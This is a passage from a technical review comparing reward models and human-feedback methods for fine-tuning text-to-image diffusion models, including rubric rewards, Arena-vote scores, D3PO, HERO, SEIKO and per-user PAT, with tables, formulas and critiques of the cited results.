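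On held-out pairs, HPSv3++ predicted the text-following verdict 88.1% of the time and the aesthetic verdict 79.1%. These figures may be too high, because the test pairs went through the same filter, and one of the filtering models was the predecessor of HPSv3++. A comparison of image models trained with the two rewards is less exposed to this problem. Twelve people compared images for 100 prompts from two copies of Qwen-Image, one trained with HPSv3 and one with HPSv3++, and preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. They judged prompt match and overall quality together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better prompt match.

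The score also takes the stage of training as an input, and its values spread further apart as training goes on. In one example, the spread grew from 1.23 to 2.67, while HPSv3's shrank from 1.07 to 0.82. Since GRPO rescales each group's rewards, the wider spread helps only if the score also ranks the images better.

### Combining preference with rubrics

Ban and colleagues' later paper, from October 2026, builds a reward from four parts. A rubric here means a written list of yes-or-no criteria.

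| Part | What it measures | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | How much people would like the image, from PickScore or a new score trained on Arena votes | Always |
| Faithfulness | Whether everything the prompt asked for is there | Always |
| Constraint | Whether the image avoids things the prompt excludes or doesn't want | Only on prompts that call for strict adherence |
| Hack detectors | Whether the image has garbled text, or has drifted towards photography when the prompt asked for another style | Only where the fault would conflict with the prompt |

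A language model classifies prompts in advance as strict or not. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is not, because it leaves room for invention. Two of the paper's authors labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model about whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

The first three parts are each rescaled to a common spread over the whole batch and added with equal weights. The detectors work as a veto. If $z$ is the rescaled preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the preference term becomes

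$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Suppose an image scores +1.5 for preference and +0.5 for faithfulness, a total of 2.0. If a detector finds garbled text, the preference term drops to 0 and the total to 0.5. A preference score of −0.8 would not change. An image without the fault earns nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check.

The method subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within the group. A group of images with nearly equal rewards therefore produces small advantages, unlike in standard GRPO.

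Ban and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter generator FLUX.2-dev with several versions of this reward. Two AI judges then compared each result with the base model on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall improvement. These results use PickScore as the preference part:

| Reward or variant | Gemini-3.5-flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
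| Preference + faithfulness | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| + constraint on every prompt | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| + constraint on strict prompts only | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| + detectors as a veto | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| + detectors as an added reward | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| Average of the models with and without the veto | 0.626 | 0.623 |

Preference and faithfulness worked much better together than either did alone. Applying the constraint to every prompt made the images worse, in part because it stripped out harmless background detail. Limiting it to strict prompts fixed this, though by Gemini's verdict the gain over preference and faithfulness was negligible. (The paper's text claims a gain of 4.9 points here, but its table supports only 0.4.)

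Using the detectors as an added reward did serious damage, and using them as a veto helped little. They were beneficial only when Ban and colleagues averaged the parameters of the models trained with and without them. Averaging two versions from the same training run helped less.

Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.016, and the paper reports only one training run per version. Each run's best checkpoint was also chosen using Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts, which somewhat inflates the win rates in the Gemini column. The large differences are probably real, but those of one or two points may not be.

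The full method raised FLUX.2-dev's rating by 69 points on Arena's public leaderboard, where users vote without knowing which model made which image. Under the usual rating formula, that means people would choose the trained model over the base model about 60% of the time. Several of the researchers work for Arena, which collects votes from the same population that uses the deployed model.

All these figures measure overall preference. The model trained only on faithfulness lost almost two thirds of its comparisons, but it might still be the best of the models at drawing exactly one rose when the prompt asks for one.

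### Do five million votes remove the mismatch?

The new preference score in the October paper was trained on about 5 million Arena votes, nearly ten times as many comparisons as PickScore had. The votes cover images from more than 100 generators. The new score also starts from a far larger network, with 27 billion parameters. If PickScore's weakness were a shortage of general data, the new score should be clearly better.

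| Generator and reward | Judge | Arena score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, preference only | Gemini | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| FLUX.2-dev, final averaged model | Gemini | 0.660 | 0.626 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.572 | 0.623 |
| Ideogram-4, preference + text reader | Gemini | 0.266 | 0.334 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.285 | 0.403 |
| Ideogram-4, with faithfulness and constraint | Gemini | 0.553 | 0.537 |
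| | GPT-5.4 | 0.623 | 0.525 |

Neither the Arena score nor PickScore is consistently the better reward. On FLUX.2-dev, the Arena score comes out ahead when Gemini is the judge, and PickScore does when GPT-5.4 is. On Ideogram-4, training with either score as the only reward besides text accuracy made the generator much worse, and the Arena score did more harm. When either was the sole reward for FLUX.2-dev, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

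More votes helped within the full method, where the reward always included rubrics. Ban and colleagues repeated the training with earlier versions of the Arena score, and Gemini's win rate was 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with all of them. The last increase added about 5 million votes and raised the win rate by about three percentage points.

These experiments don't measure success on a narrow task, so they can't directly show whether more votes would be enough. But there is reason to doubt it. If people prefer the landscape without the window, five million votes only make the score predict that preference more reliably, so a developer who wants to reward the window has to ask about it specifically.

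### How many labels a new reward needs

Hiranaka and colleagues justify HERO, their method of training with a person's live feedback, partly by saying that a new reward model typically needs more than 100,000 samples. The table compares this number with the figures for the rewards above. The papers mostly report numbers of labels and processors rather than prices. Tang and colleagues call proprietary judges too expensive but don't give a price.

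| Reward | Labels or questions | Who supplies them | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval's rules | No new labels | An existing detector and colour classifier | One automatic check per image |
| Arena-T2I Hard checklist | 182,230 generated questions, plus 1,810 human answers to test the judge | Gemini-3-Pro writes the questions, Qwen answers them, and one person tested the judges | 8 or 16 H200 processors for the generator, and typically 40 for the judge |
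| SpatialScore | About 80,000 pairs | GPT-5 writes the prompts, and people check every pair | 8 H20 processors for less than a day, then 32 to train the generator |
| HPSv3++ | About 309,000 verdicts, 212,000 kept | Human annotators, with checks by supervisors and two models | One pass over the new pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model, then about two more with most of it frozen |
| Arena score | About 5 million votes | Arena's users | One pass with a 27-billion-parameter model; 32 or 64 processors to train the generator |

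The general preference scores PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 all used more than 100,000 preference pairs, but a reward for a single task doesn't necessarily need that many. SpatialScore used 80,000, and it covers spatial relations in general, which is a much broader task than drawing one rose in one vase. Tang and colleagues didn't report results with fewer pairs, so 80,000 may be more than it needs.

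Far fewer human labels can be enough when an existing model already recognises what matters for the task. Hong and colleagues tuned ArtifactReward's question on about 200 labelled images, and the checklist needs no human labels for training. Even the Arena score trained on 10,000 votes, used alongside the rubrics, produced a generator that beat its base model.

These cheap rewards rely on large vision-language models that other people paid to train. They also replace labelling with computation. FLUX.2-dev's training ran for 150 rounds of 1,152 images, or 172,800 in total. With about 18 faithfulness questions per image, the judge had to answer roughly 3 million questions, minus those it could skip.

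The number of labels needed depends mainly on how well an existing model can already judge the task. Before collecting any, a developer can write down the questions, generate a hundred images and compare the model's answers with their own. If the model is nearly always right, the developer doesn't need a new reward model. If it does little better than guessing, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on spatial relations, training a reward model on tens of thousands of pairs may be worth the cost. Collecting 512 judgements from one person, the number HERO used per task, still costs far less.

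### Conditions that resist automatic checking

Several conditions in Hiranaka and colleagues' tasks are harder to check than counts, colours, positions or spelling, such as a pose that a cat could hold inside a box, a reflection that matches the scene and usable railway tracks.

A developer can phrase any of these as a question, but answering it reliably requires knowledge of anatomy, optics or engineering, and close attention to small parts of the image. A detector that finds a cat and a box would not lower the image's score if the cat's leg goes through the side of the box. Even ArtifactReward, which was tuned to catch malformed objects, chose correctly on only 80% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. Judges also struggle with fine details of ordinary layout. Ban and colleagues asked which hand held which object in a picture of the god Vishnu with eight arms, and their judges often disagreed.

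Better models may solve these problems, because there is usually a right answer to whether a cat's leg goes through a box. HPSv3++ collected human judgments that consider plausible anatomy and physical common sense, which could supply training data. But it groups these criteria with colour and composition as part of how good an image looks, so nobody can use the labels to train a score for feasible poses alone.

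Personal taste is harder to check for a different reason. Someone may recognise the picture they want without being able to say what makes it right, so they can't write a checklist question for it. Even average taste seems difficult to express this way, since the checklist about looks did slightly worse than PickScore. A general score can be trained on many people's choices, but if the goal is to please one particular person, the labels have to come from that person, because other people's may be wrong for the task.

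## Human feedback during training

In online human feedback, the current model generates a batch of images, a person judges them, and those judgments guide the next update without first going into a dataset. The reward follows the person's rules, including any that the prompt leaves out, such as the ban on showing the viewer's own train.

A person can't rate images as fast as PickScore, so an online method has fewer human labels to train on and must learn more from each one.

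### Tagging deformed hands

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the D3PO method and tried it on hands, which image generators often drew with missing or extra fingers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images for the prompt "1 hand" in groups of seven that shared the same starting noise, and a person tagged the deformed ones on a web page. Every untagged image in a group counted as better than every tagged one, so a group with three deformed hands yielded 12 comparisons and a group with seven yielded none.

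D3PO uses these comparisons without training a scoring model. Ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the base model's probability of each image by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Solving this for $r$ expresses the reward in terms of the two models: it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes the image, again up to a constant. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for language models, puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a score. D3PO does the same for single denoising steps:

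$$u = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}, \qquad L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(u_w - u_l)}\right)$$

Here $u_w$ is the value for a step of the preferred image, $u_l$ is the value for the same step of the rejected image, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round. The model being trained is identical to $p_{\text{ref}}$ at that point, so both values of $u$ are zero and each image has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. Lowering the loss makes the steps that produced the normal hand more likely and the steps that produced the deformed hand less likely.

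Applying DPO one denoising step at a time saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that applying it to a whole denoising run would take more than 100 GB, because the computer would have to store the gradients for every half-finished image.

The saving comes with two approximations. D3PO treats every step of the preferred image as better than the matching step of the rejected one, although some steps in generating a good hand can be bad. The derivation also leaves out the constant in the formula for the reward. This does no harm at the first step, because both images start from the same noise and the constants cancel. From the second step on, the half-finished images differ, so the constants may not match.

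In a test without people, these approximations seemed to do little harm. Yang and colleagues trained D3PO only on which of two images had the smaller file, the larger file or the higher predicted aesthetic quality. They trained DDPO on the actual numbers, and D3PO did nearly as well. A person who can say which image is better, but not by how much, may therefore provide enough information.

D3PO still needed many human labels. In the hand experiment, a person sorted 1,000 images in each of five rounds. A similar experiment on making images safer used ten rounds of 1,000 images, with one person labelling and another checking. Yang and colleagues also trained a model to follow prompts in general. In each of ten rounds, 16 people compared two images for each of 4,000 prompts. This came to 40,000 comparisons, an effort comparable to collecting a dataset, even though people made them during training.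 When raters then chose the best match for a prompt among images from four models, they picked the D3PO model's image 55.7% of the time and the base model's 14.7%.

### Good, bad and best

Hiranaka and colleagues designed HERO to need far fewer labels. In each round, the evaluator marks each of 64 images (128 for the hand task) as good or bad and picks the best of the good ones. A small network then turns these marks into graded rewards.

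The network takes Stable Diffusion's compressed version of an image and converts it into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x)$. It has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so it trains quickly. Its training compares three images at a time: the best one, another good one and a bad one. The aim is to make the good image's list more similar to the best image's list than the bad image's is, by a margin of 0.5. The usual way to write such a triplet loss is

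$$L = \max\big\{S(\text{best}, \text{bad}) - S(\text{best}, \text{good}) + 0.5,\ 0\big\}$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposites. (During this training a few extra layers process the lists before the comparison, and HERO ignores those layers when it calculates rewards.)

The formula printed in the HERO paper has the two similarities the other way round. The effect is easy to see with invented similarities from before and after successful training:

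| | Good image's similarity to best | Bad image's similarity to best | Loss as printed | Loss with the order above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0 |

Minimizing the loss as printed would move bad images towards the best one and good images away from it. The formula would be right if $S$ were a distance, but the paper defines it as cosine similarity. This is most likely a notation error, since a generator trained on reversed rewards would be unlikely to have improved as HERO's did. Hiranaka and colleagues have published their code, so anyone reusing the method can check the sign there.

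The reward of each image is its similarity to the best one:

$$R(x) = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x_{\text{best}})}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x_{\text{best}})\rVert}$$

The best image itself gets 1. DDPO then updates the generator with these rewards as it would with any others.

Unlike PickScore, the network assigns rewards only to images that a person has just labelled. If a bad image got a high reward, the next batch would contain more images like it, and the evaluator would mark them as bad.

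The approved images also supply the next round's starting noise. If $x_T^{\text{best}}$ is the noise behind the best image and $x_T^{(1)}, \ldots, x_T^{(n)}$ is the noise behind the good ones, the new noise comes from

$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal{N}\big(x_T^{\text{best}},\ 0.1\,I\big) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}\big(x_T^{(j)},\ 0.1\,I\big)$$

The variance of 0.1 is small compared with the ordinary noise's variance of 1, so after the first round, each new starting point has a correlation of about 0.95 with the approved one. This makes good images more common even before the generator has learned much.

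As written, the formula adds another 0.1 to the variance in every round. By the eighth round the variance would be 1.7, and the starting noise would be about 30% stronger than the noise the generator was trained on. Hiranaka and colleagues prove that the noise keeps roughly its normal size, but their proof assumes the approved noise is ordinary random noise, which is true for the first round but not for later ones. Their results show no sign that this did damage over eight or nine rounds, but it could matter in a longer run unless the program rescales the noise.

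### A third of the hands come out right

For the hand task, Hiranaka and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' prompt. An image had to show a hand with exactly five fingers, including a thumb, in a physically possible pose.

| Method | Human input | Normal hands |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 11.9% |
| Longer prompt | None | 7.5% |
| DreamBooth | Choice of 4 pictures | 28% |
| D3PO | About 5,000 labels | 33.3% |
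| HERO | 1,152 labels and 9 "best" choices | 34.2% |

HERO almost tripled the base model's success rate and matched D3PO with less than a quarter of the labels. But about two thirds of the hands were still wrong, so neither method comes close to solving the task with this generator.

The comparison with D3PO is also inexact because different people judged the two sets of hands. Hiranaka and colleagues took the 33.3% figure from Yang and colleagues' paper instead of running D3PO themselves. If one set of judges was stricter about what counts as a feasible pose, the true difference in efficiency could be larger or smaller than fourfold.

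DreamBooth is the more difficult comparison for HERO because it reached 28% with only four example pictures. HERO scored about six percentage points higher after nine rounds of labelling. On the blue rose and black cat tasks, HERO led DreamBooth by around 30 points, so the value of continued feedback varies a lot between tasks.

### Which parts of HERO matter

Hiranaka and colleagues tested HERO's parts on the narcissus task, with 512 labels and 200 test images for each version:

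| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 |
| Similarity to the average good image, without the trained network | 0.76 |
| Reward of 1 for good and 0 for bad | 0.78 |
| Similarity to the average good image, with the trained network | 0.82 |
| Full method (similarity to the best image) | 0.91 |

The plain good-or-bad reward accounts for 38 of the 51 points gained. It needs no network or "best" reward, and it still beat PickScore training (0.615), though the saved noise helped.

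Going from the plain reward to the full method added 13 points, about three and a half standard errors counting only chance variation in the test images. The three versions between 0.76 and 0.82 are too close to rank. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that graded rewards help because they separate near-best images from barely good ones. However, the person never made those distinctions; the network derives them from how much an image resembles one favourite.

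For the black cat, Hiranaka and colleagues varied how much of the noise came from the best image. Taking all of it from that image gave an average success rate of 70.8%, and spreading it evenly over the good images gave about the same. The half-and-half mixture used in the main experiment gave 75.0%, but three runs with that setting had a standard deviation of 13 points, so the mixture may be no better. Relying on a single image made the early rounds less stable. They also report that success grew more slowly from ordinary random noise, which supports the suspicion that saved noise explains some of HERO's lead over PickScore.

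Some of what a model learns from one prompt carries over to others. Using HERO, one evaluator trained a model on the word "sexy" with about 500 labels, marking images with nudity as bad. On 14 other suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art", the share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. Yang and colleagues had trained directly on those 14 prompts, with 10,000 images. HERO's result is impressive for so few labels, although 13% of the images were still unsafe. These images also started from the saved noise, so the result doesn't show how safe images generated from fresh noise would be.

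Evaluators' personal tastes also carried over to new prompts. On the mountain task, one evaluator preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. When given a new prompt about a hiker on a hilltop, the models trained on their feedback kept to green and snowy landscapes, respectively. The evidence is a set of example images, with no measured rate.

### Five minutes of labelling

Besides the half second for each good-or-bad verdict, Hiranaka and colleagues' evaluators took 3 to 5 seconds to choose the best of a batch. For 512 images in eight rounds, that gives

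$$512 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 3 = 280 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 512 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 5 = 296 \text{ seconds}$$

or just under five minutes.

The five minutes exclude waiting time. On the hand task, with 128 images per round, each update took about two and a half minutes. HERO trains on only the last few denoising steps; training on all of them would have taken about ten minutes. Nine rounds required 22 minutes of updates and about 11 of labelling, plus the time to generate the images. The evaluator has to come back every few minutes for half an hour or more, which may be more tiresome than the labelling. The published command runs the training on one graphics processor, so the hardware requirements are modest.

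Half a second may be enough to notice a missing vase, but checking a strict condition, such as whether a reflection contains everything in the scene and nothing else, surely takes longer. At five seconds per image, the labelling would take about 43 minutes. A developer would also need time to write down the condition and test the finished model, whichever reward they used.

### Asking where the answer is uncertain

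An online method can also save labels by choosing which images to ask about. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, built a method called SEIKO around this idea. Each round has three steps:

1. The current generator makes new images, and each gets a numerical rating.
2. All the ratings so far train a reward model $\hat r$, together with an estimate $\hat g$ of how wrong it might be for a given image.
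3. The generator trains on $\hat r + \hat g$, without asking for new ratings.

Adding the uncertainty to the predicted reward makes the reward optimistic. Suppose one kind of image has a predicted reward of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.55 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The totals are 0.65 and 0.75, so the generator moves towards the second kind. If those images turn out to be good, the method has found something new. If not, the next ratings lower their predicted reward and reduce the uncertainty.

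One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models on random resamples of the ratings and use their highest prediction. The models' predictions are similar where there are many ratings and differ more elsewhere.

Chasing uncertain predictions would be reckless with a fixed score, because it leads the generator towards images that the score may overrate. In SEIKO it makes sense because new ratings follow and can correct the reward model (except after the final round). Two KL penalties also limit how far the generator goes. One measures the distance from the base model, with strength $\alpha$, and the other the distance from the previous round's model, with strength $\beta$. The ideal result of round $i$ is

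$$q_i(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x) + \hat g(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right) q_{i-1}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\; q_0(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

with $q_0$ for the base model's distribution of images. With $\beta = 0$ and no uncertainty term, this is the usual reweighting of the base model. An image that the base model can never produce has $q_0(x) = 0$ and therefore never appears, which keeps the search among natural-looking pictures but also means that SEIKO can't teach the generator something entirely new.

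Separating steps 2 and 3 reduces the number of human ratings needed. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, standard PPO uses feedback directly in the update, whereas here feedback only trains the reward model. Fine-tuning can then use any number of unrated images.

Uehara and colleagues had no people rate images in their experiment. An aesthetic predictor, trained on more than 400,000 ratings, played the part of the human and supplied 15,360 answers over four rounds. The methods had the same number of answers to work with, and the table shows the average predicted quality of the images they ended up making (minus a negligible penalty):

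| How the method used the answers | Predicted quality |
|---|---|
| Directly as rewards, with PPO | 6.13 |
| In rounds, without the uncertainty term or the $\beta$ penalty | 6.24 |
| All at once, on the base model's images | 7.22 |
| SEIKO, with resampled reward models | 7.77 |
| SEIKO, with a formula for linear models | 8.17 |

SEIKO performed best. Without SEIKO's other parts, though, collecting answers in rounds did worse than collecting them all at the start (second and third rows), so feedback on the current model's images isn't automatically better than feedback gathered beforehand.

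It is also unclear how well SEIKO would work with a human rater. The predictor gives the same image the same score every time, while a person asked for thousands of ratings would tire and be less consistent. Even at half a second each, 15,360 ratings would take more than two hours. Because the goal was general attractiveness, the experiment shows that SEIKO uses numerical ratings efficiently, but not that it helps with a narrow condition.

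### Learning one person's taste from old choices

Someone who has used an image generator for a while has often left a record of choices, which can replace new labels. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use such records to build a separate reward for each user. In the method, PAT, a shared network gives each image 50 scores for different visual qualities, and each user $u$ has a personal set of weights:

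$$r_u(c, x) = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \lambda_{u,j}\; s_j(c, x)$$

The score $s_j$ is the same for everybody, but the weight $\lambda_{u,j}$ varies by person, so the reward can rank the lush bouquet first for people who prefer it and the single rose first for everyone else.

Bai and colleagues derived the 50 qualities from a list of about 512 attributes, covering areas such as art style, colour palette, composition and mood. A vision-language model marked which attributes were present in each of 50,000 images. Many attributes tend to occur together, so a second network could compress the 512 marks into 50 numbers, which helped to train the shared scorer. Fitting 512 weights to a few dozen choices would mostly fit noise, and using more than 50 numbers did not improve the predictions further.

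The weights are fitted to the user's own choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. For people with few recorded choices, Bai and colleagues write the weights as $\lambda_u = G + b_u$, where $G$ is common to all users and $b_u$ is the personal deviation. A penalty keeps $b_u$ small unless the user's choices provide strong evidence for a larger deviation, so a new user is initially assumed to have roughly average taste.

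They tested this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, predicting 50 held-out choices for each:

| Version | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone, fixed scorer | 65.9% |
| Same weights for everyone, scorer also trained on these users' choices | 69.5% |
| Personal weights, fixed scorer, no joint fitting of $G$ and $b_u$ | 74.0% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

Personal weights raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points, depending on how many choices a user had made. This is good evidence that Pick-a-Pic's users differ in stable ways that a single score can't capture. But all 631 users had made at least 61 choices, and most had made more than 110, so the result may not hold for people who have made fewer.

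The prediction task may also be easier than it looks. Because Pick-a-Pic's app replaced only the losing image, successive choices often share a prompt and an image. If the held-out choices were a random sample of each user's record, some would include an image that the same user preferred in a choice the method was given.

PAT adjusts the starting noise of each image in 30 small steps, following the gradient of the personal reward, and leaves the generator (Stable Diffusion 3.5) unchanged. Its images beat the ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. The figure was 58.5% for an earlier method that fine-tunes the generator on user profiles, and 55.7% for adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt.

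GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons after writing a profile of each user from ten of their past choices. The users never saw the images, so the 63.0% measures agreement with a language model's estimate of their taste. Personalised and ordinary images scored nearly the same on four general measures, including PickScore, which at least suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring prettier pictures.

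For a task like generating one blue rose in a vase, PAT has the same weakness as a general preference score. Its reward is a weighted sum, so a picture with a second rose can still score well if its palette is pleasing. The attributes behind its 50 scores also mostly describe how a picture looks. PAT suits someone who wants pictures that match their taste and has no fixed condition to meet.

### The limits of one judge and one prompt

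Like any other reward, online feedback needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If 12% of the hands are normal, a batch of 128 will almost certainly contain some. If the success rate is 1%, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no successes, in which case the evaluator has no good image to mark or pick as the best.

The evaluator's taste also affects the result, even when the task has a written condition. The green and snowy mountains show this, because the condition doesn't mention greenery or snow. HERO's reward makes this likely because it measures how closely an image resembles one favourite picture in every respect, including those the condition doesn't cover. That may be welcome to someone training a model for their own use. A developer who wants only to meet the condition could use the plain good-or-bad reward and accept a lower success rate, or have several people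 take turns choosing the best image. Hiranaka and colleagues didn't test the second option.

Variety tends to fall as well. They measured it as

$$D = 1 - \text{average CLIP similarity between two images in a batch}$$

and found it slightly lower after HERO's training than in the base model, though mostly higher than after DreamBooth's. Some loss is unavoidable, because the base model's variety includes roses without vases and mountains without windows. But the saved noise narrows the range further, and $D$ can't distinguish the loss of failures from the loss of different ways to succeed. Measuring it on successful images alone would.

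The number of labels needed also grows with the number of prompts. HERO uses 512 labels for one prompt, and it is hard to predict what will carry over to related prompts. At that rate, a thousand unrelated prompts would need 512,000 labels, nearly as many as the 583,747 pairs used to train PickScore.
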